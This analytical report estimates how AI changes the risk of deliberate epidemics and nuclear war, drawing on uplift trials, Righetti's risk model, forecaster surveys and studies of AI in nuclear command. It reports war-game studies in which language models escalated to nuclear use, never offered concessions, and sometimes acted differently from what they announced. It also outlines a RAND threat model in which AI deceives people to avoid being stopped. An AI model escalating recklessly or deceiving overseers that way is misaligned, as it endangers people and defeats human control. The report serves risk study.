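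The Active Site trial partly supports each side. More than half the beginners without AI kept human cells alive, a skill thought to depend on a mentor, which favours Jia and colleagues. But only one in fifteen beginners without AI finished all three core tasks, even with a stocked laboratory and harmless materials. Jia and colleagues probably have the stronger case on individual techniques. Ouagrham-Gormley has the stronger case on projects that combine many techniques over months, which no trial of AI has tested.

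RAND's Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued in 2025 that Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, had taught himself to build a large bomb. They considered his project more complex than the laboratory work needed for animal viruses. His case shows that a patient individual can learn a great deal from documents. But Breivik could see and test much of what he made, whereas a virus is invisible and a failed experiment may look like a successful one until someone tests the result. He is also only one case, and people who try and give up rarely become known.

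No published laboratory trial has tested AI help for people who already have some training, and this is the most important gap in the evidence. Such people can ask better questions and catch a model's mistakes, and they have already passed the stages where most of Active Site's beginners failed. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. Some of the requests apparently came from state laboratories. This suggests that the trials have been studying the wrong people, though it does not show how much help the scientists received or whether they were building weapons. Righetti wants pilot studies of expert teams to begin now, because such teams are harder to recruit than students and there is no agreed way to score novel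 research.

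## Estimating the chance of and deaths from AI-enabled attacks

An uplift trial measures how often people succeed in a laboratory, but the yearly risk of an attack also depends on how many people have the means, how many of them want to start an epidemic, and how far the disease would spread. Righetti combines these factors in a model, while the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters to estimate the risk directly.

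### Righetti's model

Righetti's estimate covers a virus released by one person or a group of up to five, not directed by a state or terrorist organisation. He estimates how many people have the relevant education and enough money, what share could build a known virus in a working laboratory, what share of those would also get past practical obstacles such as the police, and what share would try in a given year. The last two factors are the chance that a release starts an epidemic, which he defines as more than 10,000 deaths, and the average death toll of such an epidemic.

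The table gives his central values for three groups. An arrow marks a value that changes with AI help, and the last row is the product of the rows above it.

| Factor | Biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could build the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
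| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of a release | 0.60% → 1.21% | 0.16% → 3.43% | 0.05% → 1.04% |

Without AI, 150,000 × 20% × 67% gives about 20,000 biologists who could carry out an attack. If each has a 0.3-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 0.6%. Adding the other groups brings the yearly chance of a release to 0.81%. Righetti thinks about one release in five would start an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.16%. With AI help, the same steps give a 5.7% chance of a release and a 1.1% chance of an epidemic. The epidemic figures he reports are 0.15% without AI and 1.05% with it, from simulations that draw each factor at random from a range.

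Trained biologists account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI but a little over a fifth with it, because everyone else far outnumbers them.

"With AI help" here means that AI has passed two thresholds. In a randomised trial, AI would have to raise by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who could build a virus as complex as influenza within three months. Attack plans written with AI would also have to score 7 out of 9 from a panel of security specialists, twice what teams using only the internet scored in 2023. The Active Site trial found no clear gain on simpler tasks, so the 1.05% describes the risk from a possible future model, not today's risk.

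The first threshold is hard to meet partly because most would-be attackers would give up. Righetti estimates that about half of them drop out each time the required time doubles, so only about 8% of those willing to work for a month would continue for a year. Yet without AI, people who persist for at least a year account for 63% of the graduates' expected successes. To change the total much, AI would have to help beginners succeed within a few months.

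Righetti's summary table labels the row on practical obstacles as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but his calculation uses it as the share who succeed. His text also gives 50% for beginners, while his tables give 26%. Using 50% would raise the estimated risk with AI to about 2% a year.

### How one guess moves the result

The least certain probability in the model is the share of capable people who would try. There is no public record of a lone attacker trying to start an epidemic with a virus, so Righetti reasoned from other cases. He judged that about two science graduates in the past 30 years might have chosen a contagious disease if they had been able to, which he converted to 0.01 per million people a year. If such attempts were as common as plots against American presidents, the rate would be about 0.1. The people he surveyed gave figures of roughly 1 to 100 per million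 for trained biologists, though he thinks some of them misread the question. He settled on 0.3 per million for biologists, with a range from 0.03 to 3.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and recalculates the yearly chance of an epidemic.

| Assumption | Without AI | With AI | Increase due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's central values | 0.16% | 1.1% | 7 times |
| Willingness ten times lower in every group | 0.016% | 0.11% | 7 times |
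| Willingness ten times higher in every group | 1.6% | 11% | 7 times |
| Willingness ten times lower among biologists only | 0.05% | 0.92% | 17 times |
| Willingness ten times higher among biologists only | 1.2% | 3.3% | 2.7 times |
| AI makes nobody more willing to try | 0.16% | 0.69% | 4 times |
| AI raises graduates' success from 1% to 2%, and others' from 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.16% | 0.41% | 2.5 times |

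A tenfold change in willingness changes the result tenfold, which is more than the effect of AI. The ratio between the two columns is a little more robust because an error that affects all groups equally cancels out, but it still ranges from 2.5 to 17 in the table.

Righetti assumes that graduates and others are twice as willing to try to start an epidemic when AI is available. This is reasonable, because people are more likely to attempt something they expect to achieve. Without the doubling, the estimated risk added by AI would fall by almost half. A laboratory trial can't test the assumption, because watching volunteers grow harmless cells doesn't show who would want to start an epidemic.

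The historical record narrows the range only slightly. If there had been 150,000 capable biologists in each of the past 30 years, that would be 4.5 million person-years. A rate of 0.3 attempts per million person-years would then have produced one or two attempts on average, with about a one in four chance of none. At 0.03, no attempts would be the most likely outcome. At 3, there would have been 13 or 14 on average, so the lack of any public case counts against the top of the range. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* similarly notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 biology doctorates a year while attacks remain extremely rare.

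That argument assumes that attempts become public. For ricin, a plant poison, Righetti counts about eight known American incidents this century, or one every three years, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend one. If 29 out of 30 attempts never become public, even 3 per million would be consistent with no publicly known attempts. Intelligence agencies may know more, but outside forecasters do not have their data.

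Multiplying the stages can also mislead when an attacker has alternatives. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar formula, in which risk is the number of attacks a year times the chance of completing every stage times the harm. It shows why treating a stage as a single small probability can understate the risk. Three independent ways past an obstacle, each with a 10% chance of working, give the attacker a 27% chance of getting past it. The factors may also rise together. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

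### The two published versions

Righetti's study has two sets of headline figures. The full report gives 0.15%, 1.0% and 12,000 additional expected deaths. Righetti's summary on the website of GovAI, the research group that published the report, gives 0.1%, 0.6% and about 10,000 deaths, valued at $120 billion. The summary is undated, and Righetti doesn't explain the difference in either version.

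The web summary's 0.1% and 0.6% match the medians of the 11 outside reviewers in the full report, but the reviewers' expected deaths rose by only about 6,000. The full report also values a life at $8.75 million, while the summary's $120 billion for 10,000 deaths implies $12 million each, unless it includes other economic losses. The web summary may therefore describe a different draft. The full report is the better version to cite because it includes corrections from peer review and lists the factors needed to reproduce its results.

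The reviewers were six specialists and five superforecasters. They read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before giving their own numbers, so their agreement with him is weaker support than independent agreement would be. Some reviewers gave ranges for the same factor that did not overlap.

### The 2025 epidemic survey

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The specialists' median forecast for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 was 0.3%. Participants then forecast the risk again for each of 13 abilities that AI might acquire, assuming in each case that it had. The specialists' median rose to about 1.5% for several of these abilities, including matching the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test.

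OpenAI's o3 had already done that by April 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI had probably also reached a second ability, answering long written questions about creating biological threats well. No published evidence shows that AI has reached the most practical ability on the list, enabling 10% or 50% of non-experts to make a live influenza virus.

Taken literally, the survey therefore implies a risk of 1.5% for 2028, but this is too high for the models that passed the test in 2025 because it gives a written test too much weight. The median specialist gave a lower figure, 1.25%, if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, which would be a far more dangerous development. With that level of skill, Righetti's model would give about 3% a year from science graduates alone. Participants probably treated each ability as a sign that AI had become much more capable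 in general, but the models that passed the test did not provide the practical help that participants may have expected to accompany it.

The survey question also covers much more than terrorism. Parry and colleagues, who put a similar question to another group for the same institute, define "human-caused" to include both accidental and deliberate releases. Accidents could account for much of the 0.3%. The influenza strain that spread in 1977 closely resembled one from the 1950s, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. A common estimate is that it killed around 700,000 people. If the 1977 epidemic was human-caused, the record since 1945 contains at least one such epidemic, a rate of about 1.2% a year. If neither it nor Covid-19 was human-caused, the record contains none, which would be unsurprising at a rate of 0.3% a year.

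In other respects, the question is narrower than the danger from AI, because it leaves out chemical attacks, biological attacks that kill fewer than 100,000 people, and harm that involves no disease. Adding Righetti's 0.15% to the survey's 0.3% would double-count most of the epidemics he has in mind.

### Forecasts after the laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues asked the 77 people who predicted the trial's results to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Including financial damage makes this question slightly broader than the earlier one. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

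Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing that AI had not clearly helped the beginners. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately. The result surprised most of the group but changed the forecasts only modestly, probably because much of the risk they had in mind did not depend on chatbots helping beginners.

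They also imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, a fivefold uplift, the median forecast was 0.7%. It was 0.3% if only 5% of the AI group succeeded, and 1.3% if 50% did.

A fivefold gain in skill thus slightly more than doubled the forecast. This would happen if about a third of the risk came from people whose chances of success AI multiplied by five, and the rest of the risk stayed the same (5 × 1/3 + 2/3 = 2.3). In Righetti's model without AI, people other than trained biologists account for about a quarter of the risk, so the two methods roughly agree on how much beginners matter, even though his model leaves out accidents and states. The methods are not fully independent, because Righetti helped run both the trial and the 2025 survey.

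### Deaths in past attacks and epidemics

| Event | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Biological terrorism, 1970 to 2019 | 9 |
| Sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, 1995 | 14 |
| Iraqi chemical attack on Halabja, 1988 | Up to about 5,000 |
| Influenza, 1977 | About 700,000 |
| Covid-19 | 15 million to 20 million |
| Influenza, 1918 to 1920 | About 50 million |

Five of the nine deaths from biological terrorism came from the American anthrax letters of 2001, which also infected 17 other people, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). A government with aircraft and an industrial supply of poison carried out the Halabja attack. Based on this record, an AI-enabled attack with a chemical or a non-contagious organism would most likely kill zero to a few dozen people.

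None of these attacks used a disease that spreads between people, so they are a poor guide to how many people such a disease would kill. Righetti relies on natural epidemics instead. The range of death tolls behind his average of 2.5 million does not reach that of Covid-19. The studies and forecasts he compared mostly imply averages between 1 million and 4.5 million, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers these to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. Much of the average comes from a small chance of an enormous epidemic, and there are very few such epidemics to learn from.

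The 1918 influenza is the usual reference for a very severe outbreak. Estimates of its death toll range from about 17 million to 100 million. If it killed 50 million of the roughly 1.8 billion people then alive, the same share today would be about 230 million. Antibiotics, intensive care and vaccines would probably reduce the toll, though vaccines came too late for millions of people during the Covid-19 pandemic. An attacker might choose a disease more dangerous than those that emerge naturally in an average year, but might also choose badly or release something that fails to spread.

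### Engineered diseases

In Righetti's second scenario, AI also helps to find a new disease strain about as dangerous as Covid-19. He raises the chance that a release becomes an epidemic from 20% to 30% and the average toll from 2.5 million to 10 million, with a range of up to 100 million. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, so most of the extra danger from a new disease would come from its severity. The median specialist among the reviewers gave 0.8% and 68,000.

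*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives yearly rates for an even larger event from the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people. The superforecasters' answers imply a rate of 0.04% to 0.06% a year. The answers of 14 biological specialists imply 0.18% a year before 2030 and 0.35% a year between 2030 and 2050.

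The 0.35% is slightly higher than the 0.3% that specialists gave in 2025 for an epidemic that kills only 100,000, although the larger event must be less likely. The groups and periods differ, and 14 people is a small sample. But forecasts in the nuclear surveys also barely changed when the death toll did. For tens of millions of deaths, the superforecasters' rate fits better with the later surveys, although it also predates chatbots that could pass virology tests.

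### State programmes

Righetti's model leaves out governments, which have run the largest biological programmes. He cites estimates that the Soviet Union spent about $35 billion on its programme, the United States about $700 million, Iraq $80 million and South Africa $30 million. A small state can therefore afford a programme. During the Second World War, Japan's army spread plague and other diseases in China, killing at least thousands of people, or by some estimates hundreds of thousands. In the 1970s Rhodesia killed hundreds of African nationalists with chemical and biological agents.

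The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) thinks states are unlikely to launch large biological attacks soon, because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. It adds that the US State Department has concerns about North Korea, Iran, Russia and China. Fear of infecting its own population would not restrain a state that used a non-contagious agent. Righetti cites a 1993 US estimate that 100 kilograms of anthrax released over Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. The anthrax letters of 2001 contained about 5 grams, and he thinks production on the larger scale is beyond a lone attacker.

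AI probably raises a state's chance of success less than it raises a beginner's, since states already employ specialists. It might still make a state's programme faster, smaller and easier to hide, or its products more dangerous. More programmes would also mean more accidents, such as the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk, which killed more than 60 people. Skills and materials can also pass from governments to armed groups. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges that more wars outside the great powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, mainly by making attackers more likely to succeed. None of the yearly figures above separates out state attacks, so Righetti's total is best read as a lower limit on the risk of deliberate epidemics.

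### Whether a pathogen could end humanity

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), three researchers at the RAND Corporation asked whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate damage to the climate. They could not show that AI could do so in any of the three cases, but they could not rule it out either.

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive. The RAND researchers thought that several pathogens together might come close to killing everyone they infected. But some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, so a single release would not be enough, and an attacker would have to find and reach them all. The researchers concluded that to cause extinction, an AI system would need to intend it, control important physical equipment, keep running without human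 maintenance, and persuade or deceive people to avoid being stopped.

Their study used scenarios and did not estimate a probability, so it has no figure to compare with Righetti's. It does show how far his lone attacker is from causing extinction. The attacker needs to succeed only once to start an epidemic, but causing extinction would require a long campaign against survivors who knew about it.

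## Judging how AI changes the nuclear risk

AI can make nuclear war more or less likely without helping anyone build a weapon, because it can change what leaders believe in a crisis and how long they have to act. The specialists in the 2024 survey put the chance of a deliberate nuclear attack before 2030 at 1%, and of one launched on a false alarm at 1.3%. Nobody has measured how AI affects the chance of a launch on a false alarm, but if AI doubled it and changed nothing else, the total would rise from 2.3% to 3.6%, and if AI halved it, the total would fall to about 1.7%.

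The nuclear and biological risks can also affect each other. Saalman (2026) notes in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* that India keeps the option of answering a major biological or chemical attack with nuclear weapons. An AI-enabled attack by a small group could therefore lead to nuclear war if India wrongly blamed a rival government, and biological attacks are the hardest kind to trace. Multiplying the two yearly probabilities would probably underestimate the chance of both disasters.

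### What is known about AI in nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures a state uses to detect attacks and to order or withhold nuclear use. Kristensen and Korda think AI now contributes to many of these systems, although all nine nuclear-armed states keep them highly secret. They assume that AI mainly does support work, such as predicting when equipment will need repair, running training simulators and routinely monitoring forces, and that states do not yet rely on it for targeting, crisis advice or launch authority. This is an informed assumption because no government publishes a full list of its uses of AI in NC3.

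SIPRI researcher Saalman searched official documents, technical journals and industry reports from China, India and the United States. The United States publishes far more than the other two, and most of its confirmed uses of AI are far from any launch decision. For example, drones inspect the surface of B-52 bombers, and OpenAI has agreed to let up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories use its models, partly for work on nuclear security. But in March 2025 General Cotton told senators that US Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", which is much closer to crisis advice than maintenance is.

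Chinese sources give some idea of what China is developing, but not of what it has deployed. A state missile company began work in 2015 on using AI to combine data from several radars, and an air force academy has reportedly used AI to predict the paths of hypersonic weapons. Indian diplomats refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons with Saalman. Her survey does not cover Russia, which inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter that could pass on a launch order if an attack killed the country's leaders. Perimeter dates from the 1980s, so automation in nuclear command long predates today's AI.

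### Faulty warning and shorter decision time

Missile warning systems use satellite and radar signals to detect an incoming attack. An AI classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort signals into types, could interpret these signals faster than people and detect patterns they would miss. But nobody has recorded a real nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train the classifier on simulations and test launches. It could misclassify an unusual event that resembled neither.

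Even a very accurate classifier would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system classifies one ambiguous event a day and mislabels one in 10,000 as an attack. It would give a false alarm about once every 27 years. If a real surprise attack came once in 400 years on average and the system always detected it, about 15 of every 16 alarms would be false.

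Officers have guarded against such errors by comparing different sensors, as they did in the false alarms of 1979 and 1995. If a satellite and a radar each misjudge one event in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both will misjudge the same event one time in 100 million. That protection may disappear if one program combines the data before anyone sees it, since a single fault in that program could make both sensors appear to confirm an attack.

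A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and detecting it, assessing the warning and reaching the president use up much of that time. Faster analysis by AI could leave leaders more time to think. It could also encourage a government to adopt a policy of firing before enemy missiles land, which is impractical with a slow warning system. The benefit depends on whether leaders use the time saved to check the warning or simply launch sooner.

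The closest real-world evidence comes from conventional air defence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries, which classify targets automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The crews had very little time to question what their screens showed. A nuclear launch needs a national leader's approval, and more people would have a chance to object, so the same error would be less likely to end in a launch. But the Patriot cases show that human approval is a weak safeguard when the person has little time and no independent information.

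Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cyber policy specialist whom Saalman cites, raises the opposite danger, that officers might doubt a correct warning in an emergency because they cannot easily see how an AI system reached it. A government that expected such doubts might keep its forces on higher alert to compensate.

### Tracking hidden missiles and submarines

Second-strike capability depends on weapons that an enemy cannot find or destroy. Satellites, drones and underwater sensors collect far more images and sound than analysts can examine, and AI can search this material quickly. In 2017 researchers at the University of Missouri reported that software made the search for Chinese air-defence missile sites in satellite images about eighty times faster. Those sites stay in one place, but a missile on a truck can move between satellite passes. An attacker would therefore need almost continuous coverage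 and a weapon that arrived before the truck left.

The attacker would also need to find nearly all of the launchers. China has about 28 truck-mounted DF-41 launchers. If an attacker had a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 5%, and two or three would survive on average. At 99% each, the chance of destroying them all would be about 75%. A few surviving missiles could still destroy several cities, so a first strike would be extremely dangerous for the attacker even with an excellent tracking system.

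Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University argued in 2018 that AI can cause instability by weakening confidence that retaliation would succeed, even if it cannot find every launcher. They wrote that China and Russia already worried about American technology for tracking mobile launchers, and that leaders who feared losing their weapons would feel more pressure to fire early. A missile shield such as Golden Dome would strengthen this fear.

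Submarines are harder to find than trucks, because seawater blocks light and radar, and sound behaves unpredictably in it. A 2024 paper from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory nevertheless warned that AI, advanced sensors and uncrewed vehicles could threaten American missile submarines. The paper proposed truck-mounted missiles as a supplement, so it may have overstated the threat to submarines. The limits of present equipment also reduce that threat. One underwater drone that an Indian company displayed in 2020 could operate for eight hours, while a submarine on patrol stays at sea for months. But a breakthrough in finding submarines would be much more serious for Britain, which relies on a single submarine at sea, than for the United States.

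States can respond with decoys, with signals that confuse the enemy's software, or with attacks on the enemy's satellites and sensors. Chen and Zhu conclude that all three could make misjudgement more likely. For instance, destroying an enemy's reconnaissance satellites to protect one's own missiles would look much like the start of a first strike.

No public evidence shows that any state can continuously track another's mobile missiles or submarines. For now, the danger comes mostly from what governments expect. A government that thinks its forces may become visible in ten years has a reason to build more warheads today or prepare to launch on warning. China is doing both, although it has other reasons, and nobody outside its leadership knows how much AI influences these decisions.

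### AI advice in a crisis

A leader or a general might ask a language model to interpret an enemy's actions or suggest a response. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, published in 2024 by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, describes an early test of how models behave in such situations, in which they played the governments of eight imaginary countries. All five models tended to escalate, and in rare cases one chose to use nuclear weapons.

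In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), of King's College London, tested newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, 21 games in all. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the computer occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one.

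Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of shorter-range weapons for limited military purposes, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself. He gives each option a score, and the table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation.

| Model | Tactical use or higher (450+) | Strategic threat or higher (850+) | All-out war (1,000) |
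|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only one of the three all-out wars was deliberate, and Gemini chose it. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

Payne's 95% figure may include games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon, because the scale scores threats as well as strikes. A strategic nuclear threat scores 850, well above the 450 for tactical use, even though nothing is fired. A game in which a model jumped straight to that threat could therefore count towards the 95%. In one game Claude chose the threat and described it as "staying below actual nuclear use".

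The rules also rewarded escalation. After each turn, the player who had chosen the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices. A large enough lead won the game. Nuclear fighting damaged both sides' forces, but victory depended on territory. One leader's profile described him as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and in one scenario a player was told that its opportunity might not come again. A model that never made concessions was partly following these incentives.

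A game like this is weak evidence about what governments would do, because the models' choices had no real consequences. Leaders fear for their families, countries and place in history, and they consult advisers and allies who may refuse to go along. People also give alarming answers when the stakes are imaginary. In a survey published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that most Americans would approve of a nuclear strike killing 100,000 Iranian civilians if it saved the lives of 20,000 American soldiers.

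But the lack of real stakes does not fully explain the models' behavior. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, studied records of American war games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the officials and officers who played them were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even though they had no more at stake than the models did. According to Payne, a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrains people, or may have learned from Cold War texts that treat small nuclear weapons as usable.

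His most useful result concerns deadlines. In games without one, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical use 17% of the time and lost to both other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it reached that level every time. The two kinds of game also had different stories, so the deadline may not be the whole cause. But a military office that found a model cautious on calm, open-ended questions could badly misjudge the advice the same model would give with an hour to decide.

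The models Payne used were not the most capable available, and newer ones may behave differently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such tests to decisions about proliferation and arms control. A model could also help without having good strategic judgment, for example by listing explanations for an enemy's movements that tired officials had overlooked, or by finding the relevant page of an old agreement. Those uses are safer than asking it what to do next, but a leader in a hurry may not keep the two separate.

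### Intrusion into military networks

An attacker who broke into a nuclear command network could steal information, block messages or insert false ones. Software that finds and exploits weaknesses with little supervision would let a government attempt many more intrusions, and might enter systems its operators had not meant to touch. A government that discovered an intrusion might believe that someone was disabling its weapons before a strike. This risk is separate from the direct harm of cyberattacks on hospitals or power grids.

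That belief could be mistaken even if the intrusion was real. Some American satellites that warn of nuclear missiles also support conventional operations, so a spy interested only in a conventional war might raise fears of a nuclear attack. An intruder could also tamper with an AI warning system's training data so that the system ignored certain missiles or reported ones that did not exist.

There is little public evidence about how secure these networks are. General Cotton called strong cybersecurity critical for protecting NC3 from attack or manipulation but did not describe any incident. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly all the new American weapons they tried to break into between 2012 and 2017. In one case a team of two gained full control of a system within a day. The office did not identify the weapons, and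 networks that control existing nuclear forces may be better protected.

Age and isolation used to provide some of that protection. Until 2019 the network that sent orders to American missile crews ran on eight-inch floppy disks. The United States is now modernising its NC3, replacing worn-out parts but also adding software and connections that an intruder could attack. Defenders can use AI as well, and in 2020 the Chinese military reportedly bought an AI system for detecting cyber threats. Nobody outside these programmes can say which side benefits more. An intruder would still struggle to launch a weapon, because a launch requires codes and the cooperation of crews. The more plausible danger is that leaders would lose confidence in their warnings or their ability to retaliate.

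### How AI could lower the risk

One argument that AI could be stabilising is that people have sometimes judged warnings badly. A system that recognised a research rocket or a training tape at once would remove a cause of past false alarms. Chen and Zhu, who worry about tracking, also wrote that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when they distrust one another's words. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and help governments check each other's arsenals under arms control agreements.

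Verification may be the more promising of the two uses. AI could make the Federation of American Scientists' plan for counting launchers by satellite more practical by examining images of a whole country and pointing analysts to changes. It would not show what is inside a missile or a closed tunnel. The US nuclear weapons agency also uses AI to search large amounts of data for signs of illicit nuclear work.

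Software that can count launchers for a treaty could also help to target them, but the two tasks need different information. Checking a limit requires an accurate total, which can come from images that are several weeks old. Destroying a mobile missile requires a position that is at most minutes old. Governments could therefore agree to exchange delayed images, which would support verification but be of little use for a first strike against mobile targets.

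AI could improve warning of an attack without any arms-control agreement, but this helps only if officers understand the system's errors and leaders use the time it saves. AI could also help verify agreements, but none now limits American, Russian or Chinese long-range forces. If AI is still confined mostly to support tasks, its current effect on nuclear risk, whether good or bad, is probably small compared with the fivefold gap between the specialists' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of nuclear catastrophe. That could change quickly if a government connected AI to warning or targeting.

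### Promises of human control

The United States made the most detailed public promise in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, pledging to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. General Cotton repeated the wording in March 2025. The Trump administration did not publish a nuclear review that year, and Saalman found that it had neither reaffirmed the policy in one nor explicitly overturned it.

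Britain and France joined the United States in a similar promise in a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. SIPRI (2025) cites the paper among the main commitments. Britain also promised in its defence AI strategy that year to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times.

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such understanding between the United States and China. It covers less than the American promise, which also includes actions that inform the decision and so should apply to warning and assessment. The understanding with China would still allow a human to make the final decision using a warning that only an AI system had checked.

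China's later language is vaguer. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control asks for human control over "relevant weapons systems", a phrase it used in 2021, without mentioning nuclear weapons. This does not withdraw the 2024 understanding, but it gives other governments less to hold China to. China and India have declined to endorse the 2024 plan of action from an international summit on military AI, which calls for human control over nuclear use and is supported by 63 countries, including the United States. Russia has not joined any of these statements.

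SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* notes that governments generally agree on the principle of human control but not on what it requires. A president who has a few minutes to accept or reject a machine's conclusion is formally in control. A stricter standard would require people to examine at least one source of evidence that the AI system had not processed. Inspectors could not easily confirm compliance with either standard, since governments keep the software secret and can change it overnight. Saalman suggests beginning talks with particular uses of AI, about which technical publications already reveal a good deal.

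In 2025, according to Kristensen and Korda, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution specifically on the risks of AI in NC3. Such resolutions express the views of the governments that vote for them but are not binding.

Before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* urged them to open high-level talks on nuclear risks and rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. They agreed instead to a broader dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments could use either to discuss nuclear command, but a US-Chinese meeting on AI in May 2024 ended without a joint statement. The Americans reportedly wanted to discuss managing risks, while the Chinese wanted fewer restrictions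 on technology. The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026 added no commitment on AI.

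## Comparing the two risks in likelihood and severity

To make forecasts of nuclear war and of AI-enabled attacks comparable, the table converts the main ones to a yearly chance and a minimum number of expected deaths, which is that chance multiplied by the forecast's death threshold. The biological rows cover human-caused epidemics or engineered diseases, because few forecasters have considered AI-enabled attacks with other weapons. The 2022 rows come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran just before the release of ChatGPT.

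| Danger | Source | Date | Deaths at the threshold | Yearly chance | Floor (deaths a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Williams and colleagues, specialists | 2024 | 10 million | 0.25% | 25,000 |
| Nuclear | Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | 2024 | 10 million | 0.05% | 5,000 |
| Nuclear | Tournament, nuclear specialists | 2022 | 800 million (10% of humanity) | 0.11% | 880,000 |
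| Nuclear | Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | 800 million | 0.05% | 400,000 |
| Epidemic | Forecasting Research Institute, specialists | 2025 | 100,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| Epidemic, if AI matches top virologists on a test | Forecasting Research Institute, specialists | 2025 | 100,000 | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| Epidemic started by a lone attacker or tiny group | Righetti, without AI help | 2025 | 10,000 | 0.15% | 15 |
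| Epidemic started by a lone attacker or tiny group | Righetti, with AI help | 2025 | 10,000 | 1.05% | 105 |
| Engineered disease | Tournament, biological specialists | 2022 | 80 million (1% of humanity) | 0.18% | 140,000 |
| Engineered disease | Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | 80 million | 0.05% | 40,000 |

The floors run from 15 deaths a year to 880,000, mainly because the thresholds differ. Superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe the same yearly chance in 2022 and 2024, but the floor is 400,000 for the 2022 question and 5,000 for the 2024 one, because the 2022 question set a death toll eighty times higher. The nuclear floor of 25,000 and the epidemic floor of 300 also use different thresholds, so comparing them is misleading too.

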